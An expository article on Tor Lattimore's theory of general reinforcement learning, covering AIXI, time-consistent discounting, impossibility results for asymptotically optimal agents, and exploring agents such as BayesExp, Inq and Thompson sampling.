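# Tor Lattimore's theory of general reinforcement learning and asymptotically optimal agents

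## What problem was Tor Lattimore working on?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can learn, by trial and error, to earn reward. The program, or agent, takes an action, observes what happens, receives a number as its reward, and acts again. Most of the theory concerns small worlds with convenient properties, but Tor Lattimore, an Australian computer scientist, began his career studying an agent that knows almost nothing about its world and could be placed in practically any world. He wanted to know whether such an agent can learn to act as well as one that knew the world from the start.

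Lattimore received his doctorate from the Australian National University in 2013 under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general intelligence. He then held a postdoctoral post at the University of Alberta and, according to his biographical note, an assistant professorship at Indiana University. He joined DeepMind in London in 2017, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Tor Lattimore*. Most of his later work is on bandits, the simpler problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and he has published two books on them. He writes on his homepage that he joined DeepMind's provenance team in 2026, which works on SynthID, a system for marking AI-generated content so that software can recognise it later.

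Lattimore's doctoral thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, sets out his early programme. It describes a "grand dream" of one agent that could learn chess, do the washing up, make money in finance and write poetry if someone rewarded it for doing so. He considered the task so hard that he split it into two questions, how much data a learner needs and how much computation. He studied only the question about data, and some of the agents he constructed provably cannot run on any computer. He wanted to find how fast any agent could learn, and how large the range of possible worlds can grow before learning becomes impossible.

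*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, a 2021 work on agents that learn from little data, discusses Hutter's universal agent and says it is unclear how a theory that sets computation aside could lead to practical designs. This is a fair objection to the theory's positive results, since an agent that no computer can run is not a practical design. It applies less to impossibility results, because a problem that cannot be solved with unlimited computing power cannot be solved by any real program either.

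### The agent and its world

At each time step, the agent chooses an action from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on the history. An environment is a rule that gives the next observation and reward, or their probabilities, based on the history and the latest action.

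A diner chooses pizza or pasta every evening. The diner likes pizza better but dislikes eating the same dish twice in a row, so tonight's reward depends on last night's choice as well as tonight's. This problem is still easy, because last night's dish is all the diner needs to know about the past. It is an example of a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If there are few states and the agent can always get back to each of them, it can try every action in every state many times and average the results.

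General reinforcement learning drops these assumptions. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a later thesis from the same university, Leike writes that the environment need not be Markov or ergodic, and that the agent may see only part of it. In a non-Markov environment, a door might open only for an agent that pressed the right button a thousand steps ago. Treating the whole history as the state doesn't help the agent learn, even though it restores the Markov property on paper, because a history never recurs. The agent would never visit the same state twice, so it could not average over repeated visits. An ergodic environment is roughly one where the agent can recover from what it does. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points out that the real world is not ergodic, since losing an arm is irreversible.

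The theory must still limit which environments an agent might face. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) require only that a computer program could generate the environment. They defend this choice with a strong form of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that the physical universe is computable, perhaps with some random noise. If that is right, the class of computable environments includes every environment an agent could meet.

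The theory compares policies by their value, which is the expected sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a weight. Dividing by the total remaining weight keeps the value between 0 and 1 no matter how long the agent has been running. If the environment is known, the agent can in principle find the best policy by searching the tree of possible futures, though this takes far too much computation in practice. An agent in an unknown environment needs some way to form beliefs about it.

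### Solomonoff's mixture and AIXI

Hutter took his account of belief from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a universal method for predicting sequences. Imagine feeding random coin flips, as a program, to a universal computer. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

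A string of a million ones has a fairly large M because a very short program outputs it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so its M is tiny. M gives more weight to shorter programs, in line with Occam's razor, but it also includes every longer program that fits the data. To predict the next bit, one compares M for the two possible continuations.

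The method works because M dominates every computable probability distribution. For each such distribution μ, there is a constant c > 0 such that M(x) is at least c·μ(x) for every string x. The evidence can therefore never favour μ over M by more than the fixed factor 1/c, and a predictor that kept doing noticeably worse than μ would break that limit. Solomonoff proved that if some computable μ generates the data, the predictions of M converge to those of μ with probability 1. If a k-bit program generates the sequence deterministically, the probabilities that M gives to the wrong bit at each step add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant over the whole infinite sequence. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the bound in this form. For a 100-bit program, the total is at most about 69 plus the constant. No program can compute M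 exactly.

Solomonoff's predictor makes predictions but takes no actions. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter put a similar universal mixture inside an agent that acts, called AIXI. AIXI starts with a weight on every computable environment, about 2^(−K) for one whose shortest description has K bits. After each step it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so that environments that predicted the history badly lose weight. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted average value across all environments. Hutter calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" in his summary of his 2024 textbook. But Laurent Orseau had proved that AIXI can stop exploring too soon, and Lattimore's work on agents starts from this gap in the claim.

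Some of Lattimore's first papers were still about prediction. The most basic of them, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), examines why a preference for simplicity is needed at all. It considers a learner that sees the correct labels of some items and must guess the rest. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the labels it has seen carry no information about the others, so with two labels every algorithm is wrong half the time on average. This is the "no free lunch" theorem. On that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one. Under Solomonoff's weights, which favour simple labellings, some algorithm does better than guessing. Lattimore and Hutter call this result extremely weak, because in their proof the whole advantage comes from the labelling that gives every item the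 same label. They also describe a more useful classifier, which picks the simplest labelling that agrees with the examples. With n items, a small random share θ of them labelled, and a true rule of complexity C, its error rate is at most about 2C/(nθ). For a 500-bit rule, a million items and one label in ten, that limit is about 1 per cent. The labelled examples must be representative, however. If the rule is "copy the first bit" and the learner sees only strings that begin with 0, the simplest fit is "always 0", which is wrong for every string that begins with 1.

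A sceptic can reply that this exchanges one assumption for another. Lattimore and Hutter accept that simplicity is a bias, but answer that it favours no particular style of structure. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter dismiss the assumption that all data are equally likely as absurd for any real situation. Neither reply removes the dependence on the choice of universal computer. That choice shifts complexities by a constant, which can matter a good deal for small problems.

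Another paper, *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), tests M on data that are only partly orderly. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't guarantee that M will learn to predict the even bits, because no computable distribution generates the whole sequence. M's probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than 1, since some programs halt or loop before they print it. The paper shows that if these probabilities are rescaled at each step to sum to 1, M learns every computable pattern of this kind. Without the rescaling, it can fail even on the repeated bits. The proof that rescaling works relied on a result that four other mathematicians had shared privately, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version of it. They closed the gap with their own argument, which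 treats prediction as a game between two players and shows that the squared errors on the patterned bits have a finite sum, so the errors go to zero. Their bound grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) extends the result to a version of Solomonoff induction whose probabilities always sum to 1.

### Weighting the future

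An agent that may live forever cannot simply add up its rewards, because the total may be infinite. Averaging the rewards over longer and longer lifetimes does not solve the problem either. Hutter gives the example of an agent that can collect a single reward whenever it likes, where the reward rises towards 1 the longer it waits. An agent with a lifetime of m steps should wait until the end, but if m grows without limit, it waits forever and never collects the reward.

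The usual remedy is discounting, in which later rewards count for less. In the economist Paul Samuelson's 1937 model, still the common one, the weight of a reward depends only on how far off it is. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let it depend on the agent's age as well. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at time t. For a fixed k, these weights form a discount vector, and the vectors for all ages form the columns of the discount matrix. Lattimore and Hutter give an empirical reason for including age in the journal version, *General Time Consistent Discounting*, where they argue that age-dependent discounting describes humans best.

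Changing the weights on future rewards can make an agent change its mind. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, yet after 30 days they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + κ·delay), reproduces this reversal. With κ = 1 per day, the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44 at the start and the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23, so the larger sum wins. Thirty days later they are worth 55 and 100, so the preference reverses even though only time has passed.

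Discounting is time-consistent if this never occurs in any environment. Theorem 13 of the paper says exactly when that is: for every age k there must be a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

Each later vector must be the first one multiplied by a positive constant. This condition is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of plans. To see that it is also necessary, suppose the agent must choose between a reward r₁ at time t₁ and a reward r₂ at time t₂, with sizes that make it exactly indifferent at age 1. If its weights for t₁ and t₂ had a different ratio at age k, it would not be indifferent at that age, and a slight change in the rewards would make the two ages choose differently. So the ratio must be the same at every age. Since this holds for every pair of times, it determines the whole vector up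 to a constant.

The economist Robert Strotz showed that geometric discounting is the only consistent rule when a reward's weight depends on its delay alone. To see why, let w(n) be the weight of a reward n steps away. The reward at time t has weight w(t − 1) at age 1 and w(t − 2) at age 2. Consistency requires w(t − 2) = α(2)·w(t − 1) for every t ≥ 2. Each extra step of delay therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor g = 1/α(2), which gives the geometric form w(n) = w(0)·gⁿ.

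If discounting can depend on an agent's age, the agent will keep to its plans as long as it gives each calendar date a fixed weight, and these weights need not be geometric. Up to rescaling, all consistent discounting has this form.

Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward at all. In the paper's example, an agent may stop at any step and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. Suppose the agent values the present reward and the next one equally and ignores everything later. At the first step it can take 1/2 now or 2/3 by waiting once, so it waits, intending to stop at the second step. But at the second step it can get 3/4 by waiting again, so it does. Because the next reward is always larger, the agent never stops and earns nothing.

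If the agent instead uses geometric weights with factor 0.9, then at the first step stopping at once is worth 0.5, stopping after one delay 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, after two delays 0.81 × 3/4 = 0.6075, and after three 0.729 × 4/5 = 0.583. The agent therefore plans to wait twice, and it keeps to that plan. At the third step, stopping is worth 0.75 and waiting once more is worth 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72, so it stops. Chess programs that search to a fixed depth discount in the same way as the agent that never stops. Lattimore and Hutter remark that this seems to cause serious problems only rarely in chess programs, presumably because few games have rewards structured like those in this example.

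Small departures from consistency do only small damage. Let D(j, k) be the sum of the absolute differences between the vectors of ages j and k, over the dates that still lie ahead of both. Let T be the time beyond which the best plan made at the start expects to earn at most ε. By the start's own weights, the agent's changes of mind then cost it at most

ε + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T − 1, T).

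Rounding errors in a geometric rule are therefore harmless. For the agent that never stops, neighbouring vectors differ by a full unit at every step, so the bound does not rule out a large loss. The bound cannot be tightened much, since Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which all the vectors differ by δ and the loss is nearly (T − 2)δ. Rescaling a vector changes D but not the agent's choices, so the bound is informative only if the vectors share a common scale.

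An agent that knows its preferences will change can take this into account when it plans. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game, each choosing one action and each with its own weights for the rewards. Suppose the first self weights the next three rewards 2, 1 and 2. It can take a reward of 4 now, which it values at 8, or take 1 now and let the second self choose between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. The first self would prefer to take 1 now and have the second self choose 1 followed by 3, which it values at 9 in total. But the second self weights the last two rewards 3 and 1, so it values the immediate 3 at 9 and the 1 followed by 3 at only 6. It will take the immediate 3, which would leave the first self with a total value of 5, so the first self does best to take the 4.

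Lattimore and Hutter prove that a policy from which no self has reason to depart always exists, even with infinitely many selves, but it need not be unique. The agent that looked two steps ahead has exactly two such policies. One stops at odd steps and earns 1/2, and the other stops at even steps and earns 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting. Other researchers have still used the game, and *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* applies it to agents whose discount factor changes from step to step.

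### How far ahead the agent looks

Even consistent agents differ in how much of the future matters to them. The effective horizon measures this by counting how many of the next steps carry a given share of the remaining weight. If the next h steps carry a share p, later events can change the value by at most 1 − p. Hutter's convention is to set p to one half.

With geometric weights, the horizon has a constant length. After h steps a fraction gʰ of the weight remains, and this falls to one half when h = ln 2 / ln(1/g). For g = 0.9 that is about 6.6, so just over half of the remaining weight always lies in the next 7 steps.

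If the reward at time k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), which equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), then the weights from time k onwards sum to 1/k because all the other terms cancel. The weights from time k + h onwards sum to 1/(k + h), which is half of 1/k exactly when h = k. So at age 10 half the remaining weight lies in the next 10 steps, and at age 1,000 it lies in the next 1,000. The agent grows more farsighted in proportion to its age, and because its weights belong to fixed dates, it never abandons a plan merely because time has passed.

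| Discounting | Weight at age k of a reward at time t | Time-consistent? | Steps holding half the remaining weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant horizon | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | No | About H/2 |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | Yes | Half the remaining life |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No | None, as the total weight is infinite |
| Geometric | gᵗ | Yes | The same at every age |
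| Quadratic | 1/(t(t + 1)) | Yes | k |

Later papers have continued to use these distinctions. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) adopts a fixed lifetime and cites Lattimore and Hutter for the claim that this choice is consistent. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested geometric, hyperbolic and power-law weights in turn on a simulated agent that already knew its environment, and reproduced several of the theoretical results. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its theorems from geometric weights to a wider family of time-consistent ones, again using the effective horizon.

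One argument for letting an agent's horizon grow with its age is that any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Hutter's example is that five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess. A growing horizon also spares the designer from choosing a time scale in advance, and Hutter thinks it resembles how people plan, since a person aged k years seldom plans more than about k years ahead. But a farsighted agent also has to explore further ahead to learn what its world contains, and a long experiment that goes badly uses up more of what it values. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter found that whether there is an agent that learns to act optimally depends critically on the horizon.

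## Can any agent learn to act optimally in every computable world?

An agent that has to learn about its world will make mistakes at first, so nobody can ask it to act optimally from the start. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter asked what happens in the long run instead, and they defined two standards. Let V*(t) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from step t onwards, given what has happened so far, and let V^π(t) be the value of the agent's own policy π. The agent's gap at step t is

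g(t) = V*(t) − V^π(t).

A policy has strong asymptotic optimality if, in every environment of the class,

g(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

It has weak asymptotic optimality if, in every environment of the class,

(g(1) + g(2) + … + g(n)) / n → 0 as n → ∞.

Suppose an agent's gap is 1 at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 at all other steps. After a million steps it has made six serious mistakes, so its average gap is 0.000006. This agent is weakly optimal but not strongly optimal, because the mistakes never end. Lattimore and Hutter allowed such mistakes because they believed no agent could learn its environment without them. Both standards compare the agent with the best policy available from its present position, so an agent that has permanently ruined its prospects can still count as optimal.

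The 2011 paper deals with deterministic computable environments. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues restated the definitions for environments that involve chance, where the gap, or its average, must go to zero with probability 1.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones. In 2010 Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly optimal in this class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states the conjecture in terms of strong optimality, but Orseau's result refutes both versions, since every strongly optimal agent is also weakly optimal.

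Leike's short proof uses a world where a safe action yields a reward of 1/2 at every step and an exploratory action leads into a long corridor with no reward. The corridor is so long that an agent entering it at step t can expect a value of at most 1/t. If AIXI kept entering the corridor forever, it would expect almost no reward on later trips, because a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own behaviour converges to the truth.

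But AIXI's best plan always has an expected value of at least w/2, where w is the weight AIXI gives this world at the start. The safe action is worth 1/2 in this world, and the world's weight never falls below w, because the world is deterministic and the observations always agree with it. If w is 0.1, AIXI always expects at least 0.05, and at some point it stops making trips that it expects to be worth less than that. A second computable world can be identical up to that point and then change so that exploring earns more reward. AIXI never finds out, so its value stays 1/2 below the best possible value forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

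Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and reward in a principled way. AIXI can fail because of the actions it chooses, rather than how it draws conclusions from data. Hutter had proved that if some policy learns to act optimally on every history, whoever chose the actions, then AIXI does too. Leike writes that a later version of this theorem caused great confusion, because its statement was not explicit about how the histories arise. AIXI can learn what it needs from a history produced by another policy that explores enough, but its own actions may not produce such a history.

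In some smaller classes of worlds, a Bayesian agent explores enough. Leike gives the example of ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, where the agent is strongly optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit. Exploring such a world takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible part of a growing horizon. In the class of all computable worlds, however, a growing horizon is a handicap.

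### Two worlds the agent cannot tell apart

Orseau's result left open whether a different kind of agent could succeed. Theorem 8 of the 2011 paper is a three-part answer. The first part is that, for every computable discount function, no policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

Suppose a policy is strongly optimal and discounts geometrically with factor 0.9. In the first world, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, so the best policy always plays "up" and has value 0.5. The next three steps always carry 1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent of the remaining weight, so whenever the policy begins a run of three "down" moves, its value is at most 0.365. Strong optimality requires its value to approach 0.5, so it can begin only finitely many such runs. After some step T, it therefore never plays "down" three times in a row.

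The second world is identical until T. From then on, "up" still gives a reward of 1/2, but "down" gives 0 until the agent has played it three times in a row. The third of these moves and every later "down" give 1. An agent that always plays "down" receives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, which has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. The supposedly optimal policy never plays "down" three times in a row, so it gets the same observations and rewards as in the first world, and its value is at most 0.5. Its value is therefore at least 0.31 below optimal at every step after T. For computable discount functions in general, Lattimore and Hutter obtain a gap of at least 1/4.

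A program for the second world needs only the number T and the length of the run. It does not have to compute the policy, so the argument also covers uncomputable policies. Strong optimality requires this agent to stop any serious exploration, after which the world can change without the agent noticing.

Weak optimality avoids this problem, because the policy can keep trying three "down" moves at ever longer intervals. But by the second part of Theorem 8, no computable policy is even weakly optimal. For any computable policy, there is an environment that runs the policy's program on the history so far and gives a reward of 0 if the agent takes the action the program outputs, and 1 if it takes the other action. The policy's value is therefore always 0, although the best possible value is always 1. This doesn't work against an incomputable policy, because the environment would also be incomputable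 and so outside the class.

Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computer with access to random numbers could do better, though they thought it unlikely. A similar environment defeats this kind of agent too. It can compute the policy's probabilities and reward only an action that the policy takes at most about half the time, which leaves the policy nearly 1/2 short of optimal at every step.

Lattimore and Hutter did not think that this result ruled out artificial general intelligence. The environment in the proof is about as complex as the policy it causes to fail, and the world is generally not designed to make one particular agent fail. They saw a danger when the environment is itself a learning agent, since the two could enter an arms race of growing complexity. They also noted that in practice people usually care about an agent's behavior in the near term, which asymptotic results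 don't describe.

### When the horizon grows with age

By the third part of Theorem 8, no policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal for an agent that weights the reward at time k by 1/(k(k + 1)). With this discounting, half the remaining weight at age t lies in the next t steps.

In the first world, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. Suppose the policy plays "down" from step 1,000 to step 2,000. At step 1,000, about half of the remaining weight lies in this stretch, so the value is about 0.375 instead of 0.5. The gap shrinks as the stretch goes on, but it is at least 1/16 for the first 500 steps. Those steps are a quarter of the first 2,000, so the average gap at step 2,000 is at least 1/64. The same calculation holds for any stretch from step t to step 2t, so a weakly optimal policy can play only finitely many such stretches of "down".

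The second world changes after the last of them. From then on, playing "down" from some step t to step 2t unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". Until then, the actions give the same rewards as in the first world. (The paper's printed definition of this world has "down" in the first case with reward 1/2, but the calculation requires "up".) An agent that plays "down" from step t onwards receives 1/4 over about half of its remaining weight and 1 over the other half, for a value of about 5/8. The learner never unlocks the reward, so its value is at most 1/2. The gap of about 1/8 never closes, and neither does the average gap.

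With these weights, an experiment long enough to matter takes as many steps as the agent has already lived, so it cannot become a negligible part of the agent's life. Under geometric discounting, the experiment that unlocks the reward has a fixed length, and the agent can leave ever longer pauses between attempts. Lattimore later proved in his thesis that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal if the effective horizon does not become negligible compared with the agent's age. The thesis also shows that an agent called BayesExp is weakly optimal when the horizon grows steadily but more slowly than age.

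### A policy that explores in bursts

Lattimore and Hutter constructed a policy for geometric discounting and proved in Theorem 11 that it is weakly optimal. The policy starts with a list of all deterministic computable environments. At each step it finds the first environment on the list that agrees with everything seen so far and takes the action that would be best there. At step n it also has a 1/n probability of starting a burst of exploration, in which it chooses actions by coin flips for log n steps.

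The agent settles on one model after finitely many steps. It never returns to an environment that the history has contradicted, so it can only move down the list. It never moves past the true environment, because the history never contradicts that one. The model it settles on may be false, but nothing the agent sees ever contradicts it.

Suppose that this final model is false and that the agent loses a noticeable amount of value on average by following it. Between bursts, the agent acts on the model and the model's predictions come true, so the model must be wrong about a better path that the agent is not taking. If the agent followed that path for about one effective horizon, it would see something the model did not predict. During a burst, coin flips may happen to take the agent along this path. If this takes h steps and there are two actions, the chance is 2^(−h), which is small but the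 same in every burst. The burst probabilities 1/n sum to infinity, and Lattimore and Hutter show that infinitely many bursts begin while the agent is losing value by following the model. With probability 1, at least one of these bursts follows the better path and reveals the model's error. The agent would then reject the model, which contradicts the assumption that the model is final. The final model may therefore be false, but acting on it must be optimal on average.

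The bursts have to become longer because, for any fixed length, some world has a reward that takes more moves to reach. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.1, and "down" gives nothing until the twentieth "down" in a row, which gives 1, as does every later one. With a discount factor of 0.9, always playing "down" is worth 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135, compared with 0.1 for always playing "up", but an agent whose bursts last ten steps might never discover this.

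Exploration must also be rare enough not to affect the long-run average. The expected number of exploratory steps among the first n is the sum of (log k)/k for k up to n, or about (log n)²/2. With natural logarithms, that is about 95 exploratory steps in the first million, in roughly 14 bursts. The share of time spent exploring goes to zero, and so does the share of time in which a burst is close enough to affect the value.

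However, the theorem gives no useful guarantee of how fast the agent learns. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next 22 or so steps carry nine tenths of the remaining weight. If only one sequence of 22 actions exposes a false model, a long enough burst of random actions has about a one in 4 million chance of finding it. The agent is expected to make only about log n bursts by step n, so it would not reach 4 million bursts until the step number had more than a million digits.

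The policy is also incomputable, as the second part of Theorem 8 requires. No program can search for the first environment that agrees with the history, because no program can list all and only the computable environments. A computer with a source of random numbers could run the policy for smaller classes that a program can list. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of Markov decision processes with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

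### How chance makes strong optimality possible

Lattimore and Hutter defined a policy as a function that gives one action for each history. Leike stresses that their negative results on strong optimality and on long horizons hold only for such deterministic policies. In the example with three "down" moves, the proof relies on a step T after which the policy never makes all three. A policy that acts at random may have no such step.

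Suppose the agent plays "down" at step t with probability t^(−1/3), choosing independently at each step. At step 1,000 it plays "down" one time in ten, and at step one million one time in a hundred, so its expected loss in the first world goes to zero. The probability of three "down" moves in a row is about 1/t, and these probabilities sum to infinity. With probability 1, the agent therefore makes the three moves infinitely often and finds the reward in the second world. If it instead committed in advance to long runs of "down", its value would keep dropping at the start of every run, no matter how much time had passed.

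Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this idea to build an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq usually chooses its actions in the same way as AIXI. It also considers expeditions, which are plans for exploring over the next m steps. For each m it finds the expedition with the highest expected information gain, a measure of how much the results would change its beliefs. At every step it may begin one of these or continue one that could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. The probability of taking the action that a given expedition prescribes is

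the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × (expected information gain),

where η is a constant. There are at most m possible starting points for each length m, so the first limit allows a total of 1/(m(m + 1)) for that length. Over all lengths this adds up to 1, so the probabilities never exceed 1 in total. The second limit makes Inq explore less as it has less to learn.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable probabilistic environments. They choose the initial weights so that the total information to be gained is finite. If some expedition remained informative, Inq would keep completing it and eventually gain more than this total. The expected gain from every expedition must therefore go to zero, and the probability of exploring goes to zero with it. When even the most informative expedition of length m would yield almost no new information, Inq can predict the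 results of any plan of that length and so choose the best one.

The last step requires a bounded horizon, which means that for any small share of the remaining weight, some fixed number of steps always covers the rest. Geometric discounting has this property. If the horizon keeps growing, Inq may learn to predict any fixed number of steps ahead but still not as far as it needs to. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class, but they left the question open.

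Inq cannot run on a computer either, but an approximate version can. The researchers tested one in simulated grids where entering one particular cell gave a reward with probability 0.75. Over 50 runs, it did about as well as BayesExp and a Thompson sampling agent on a 10 × 10 grid, and better than the Thompson sampling agent on a 20 × 20 grid. These results support Inq's way of exploring, but tests in such small worlds cannot show whether Inq is strongly optimal in every computable world.

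### An agent without a model of the world

AIXI, Inq and the burst policy all use explicit models of the environment to choose their actions. Much practical reinforcement learning uses no such model and instead learns directly how much reward to expect after each action. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee prove that an agent of this kind, called AIQI, can come as close to strong optimality as its designer chooses. For any ε > 0, AIQI can be set up so that, with probability 1, the gap is at most ε plus a term that shrinks to zero.

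AIQI uses a Solomonoff-style Bayesian mixture to predict its own future rewards. For each action, it predicts the discounted sum of its rewards over a fixed number of steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small constant probability it chooses at random. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof allows it to choose at random once in a thousand steps on average and to predict its rewards over the next 66 steps. The true sum is known only after those steps, so AIQI learns from sums recorded at widely spaced intervals. Its random choices never become rarer, so it eventually tries every short sequence of actions, but this also keeps its gap from optimal performance above zero.

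Kim and Lee read the first part of Theorem 8 as saying that no deterministic policy can achieve a tolerance below 1/4. The proof in the 2011 paper directly supports this only for tolerances below 1/8, because an agent may lose no more than 1/8 from one run of "down" moves in the proof's first world. Neither limit applies to AIQI, because it acts partly at random.

AIQI's guarantee depends on an assumption called a grain of truth. The agent's mixture must give some positive weight to the correct rule for predicting its own rewards. That rule depends on how AIQI will behave, and AIQI's behaviour depends on the mixture, so the assumption is partly about the agent itself. Inq needs to assume only that the true environment is among those it considers. Kim and Lee point to a known way to satisfy AIQI's assumption with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs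 that consult the same device. It sometimes answers at random to avoid contradictions. A program with access to the oracle must also be able to simulate the environment.

AIQI also learns less than AIXI from a history produced by another policy. It may learn which action is best for an agent that keeps following that policy, which may not be the best action for AIQI. Kim and Lee construct cases in which AIXI would learn to act optimally from such a history but AIQI would not.

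## How should such an agent explore, and what does exploring cost?

The burst policy of 2011 explores at random, which makes it extremely slow. An agent with beliefs about its world can choose its experiments more sensibly. Lattimore helped develop three agents that do this.

### Seeking knowledge instead of reward

In 2011 Orseau described an agent that ignores reward and looks for observations it cannot predict. This works in deterministic worlds, where every surprise means there is something left to learn, but it fails in random ones. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explains that the agent may stare at television static forever, because the static never becomes predictable.

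Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by having the agent maximise information gain. Let w(ν) be the agent's current weight on environment ν, and let ξ be the weighted mixture of all the environments. The expected information gain of a plan is

the sum over all ν of w(ν) × KL(ν, ξ),

where KL(ν, ξ) measures how far ν's predictions for that plan differ from the mixture's. If all the environments make the same predictions, the gain is zero, however random those predictions are.

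Suppose the agent considers two worlds equally likely. A coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time in one and 25 per cent in the other, while a television shows random black or white dots in both. The agent gives each outcome of the coin and the television a probability of one half, so the 2011 agent values them equally. A coin toss gives 0.19 bits of information about which world the agent is in and a dot gives none, so the new agent tosses the coin.

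Orseau and colleagues prove that this agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. As with Inq, the proof relies on the amount of information to gain being finite. The agent also avoids actions that it expects to lead into inescapable traps, where there would soon be nothing left to learn. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both knowledge-seeking agents are strongly optimal in deterministic computable environments. This doesn't contradict the 2011 impossibility theorem, because the value here is information, not reward. Since these agents never try to earn reward, they solve only part of Lattimore's problem.

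### BayesExp

In his thesis, Lattimore combined this kind of exploration with AIXI's way of earning reward. His agent, BayesExp, calculates the highest expected information gain of any policy over the next effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, the agent follows the policy that achieves it for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy and checks again. The threshold shrinks towards zero over time.

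When BayesExp is not exploring, it expects to learn little from any plan, so the plan it judges best is nearly the best. Exploration also becomes rare. Suppose there are 10 units of information to gain in total, the threshold for exploring at step t is 1/√t units, and each exploration phase lasts one horizon of 22 steps. Every phase before step t had an expected gain of more than 1/√t units, so on average there are at most 10√t phases, or 220√t steps. That is 22 per cent of the first million steps, but only 2.2 per cent of the first 100 million.

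This calculation would fail if the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, so the theorem excludes that case. The theorem guarantees only weak optimality, because once BayesExp starts exploring, it continues for a whole horizon and can lose a noticeable amount of reward each time.

### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a simpler way to explore in bandit problems. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. An environment that the agent believes is 5 per cent likely to be true has a 5 per cent chance of being drawn, so the agent often tests likely environments but still occasionally tries unlikely ones.

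Leike and colleagues adapted this method to general environments. Their agent draws an environment, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Drawing a new environment at every step could prevent it from completing a long experiment. The effective horizon is the number of steps that covers all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight, and ε shrinks to zero over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent follows one policy for 22 steps when ε is 0.1 and for 44 steps when ε is 0.01.

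Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap to the best possible value goes to zero in every environment of a countable class. As data accumulate, the weights the agent gives to environments settle, and a finite set of environments holds nearly all the weight. Each of these keeps at least some minimum weight w, so the agent has a probability of at least w² of drawing the same one twice in a row. Two such draws cover a full horizon from any point between them.

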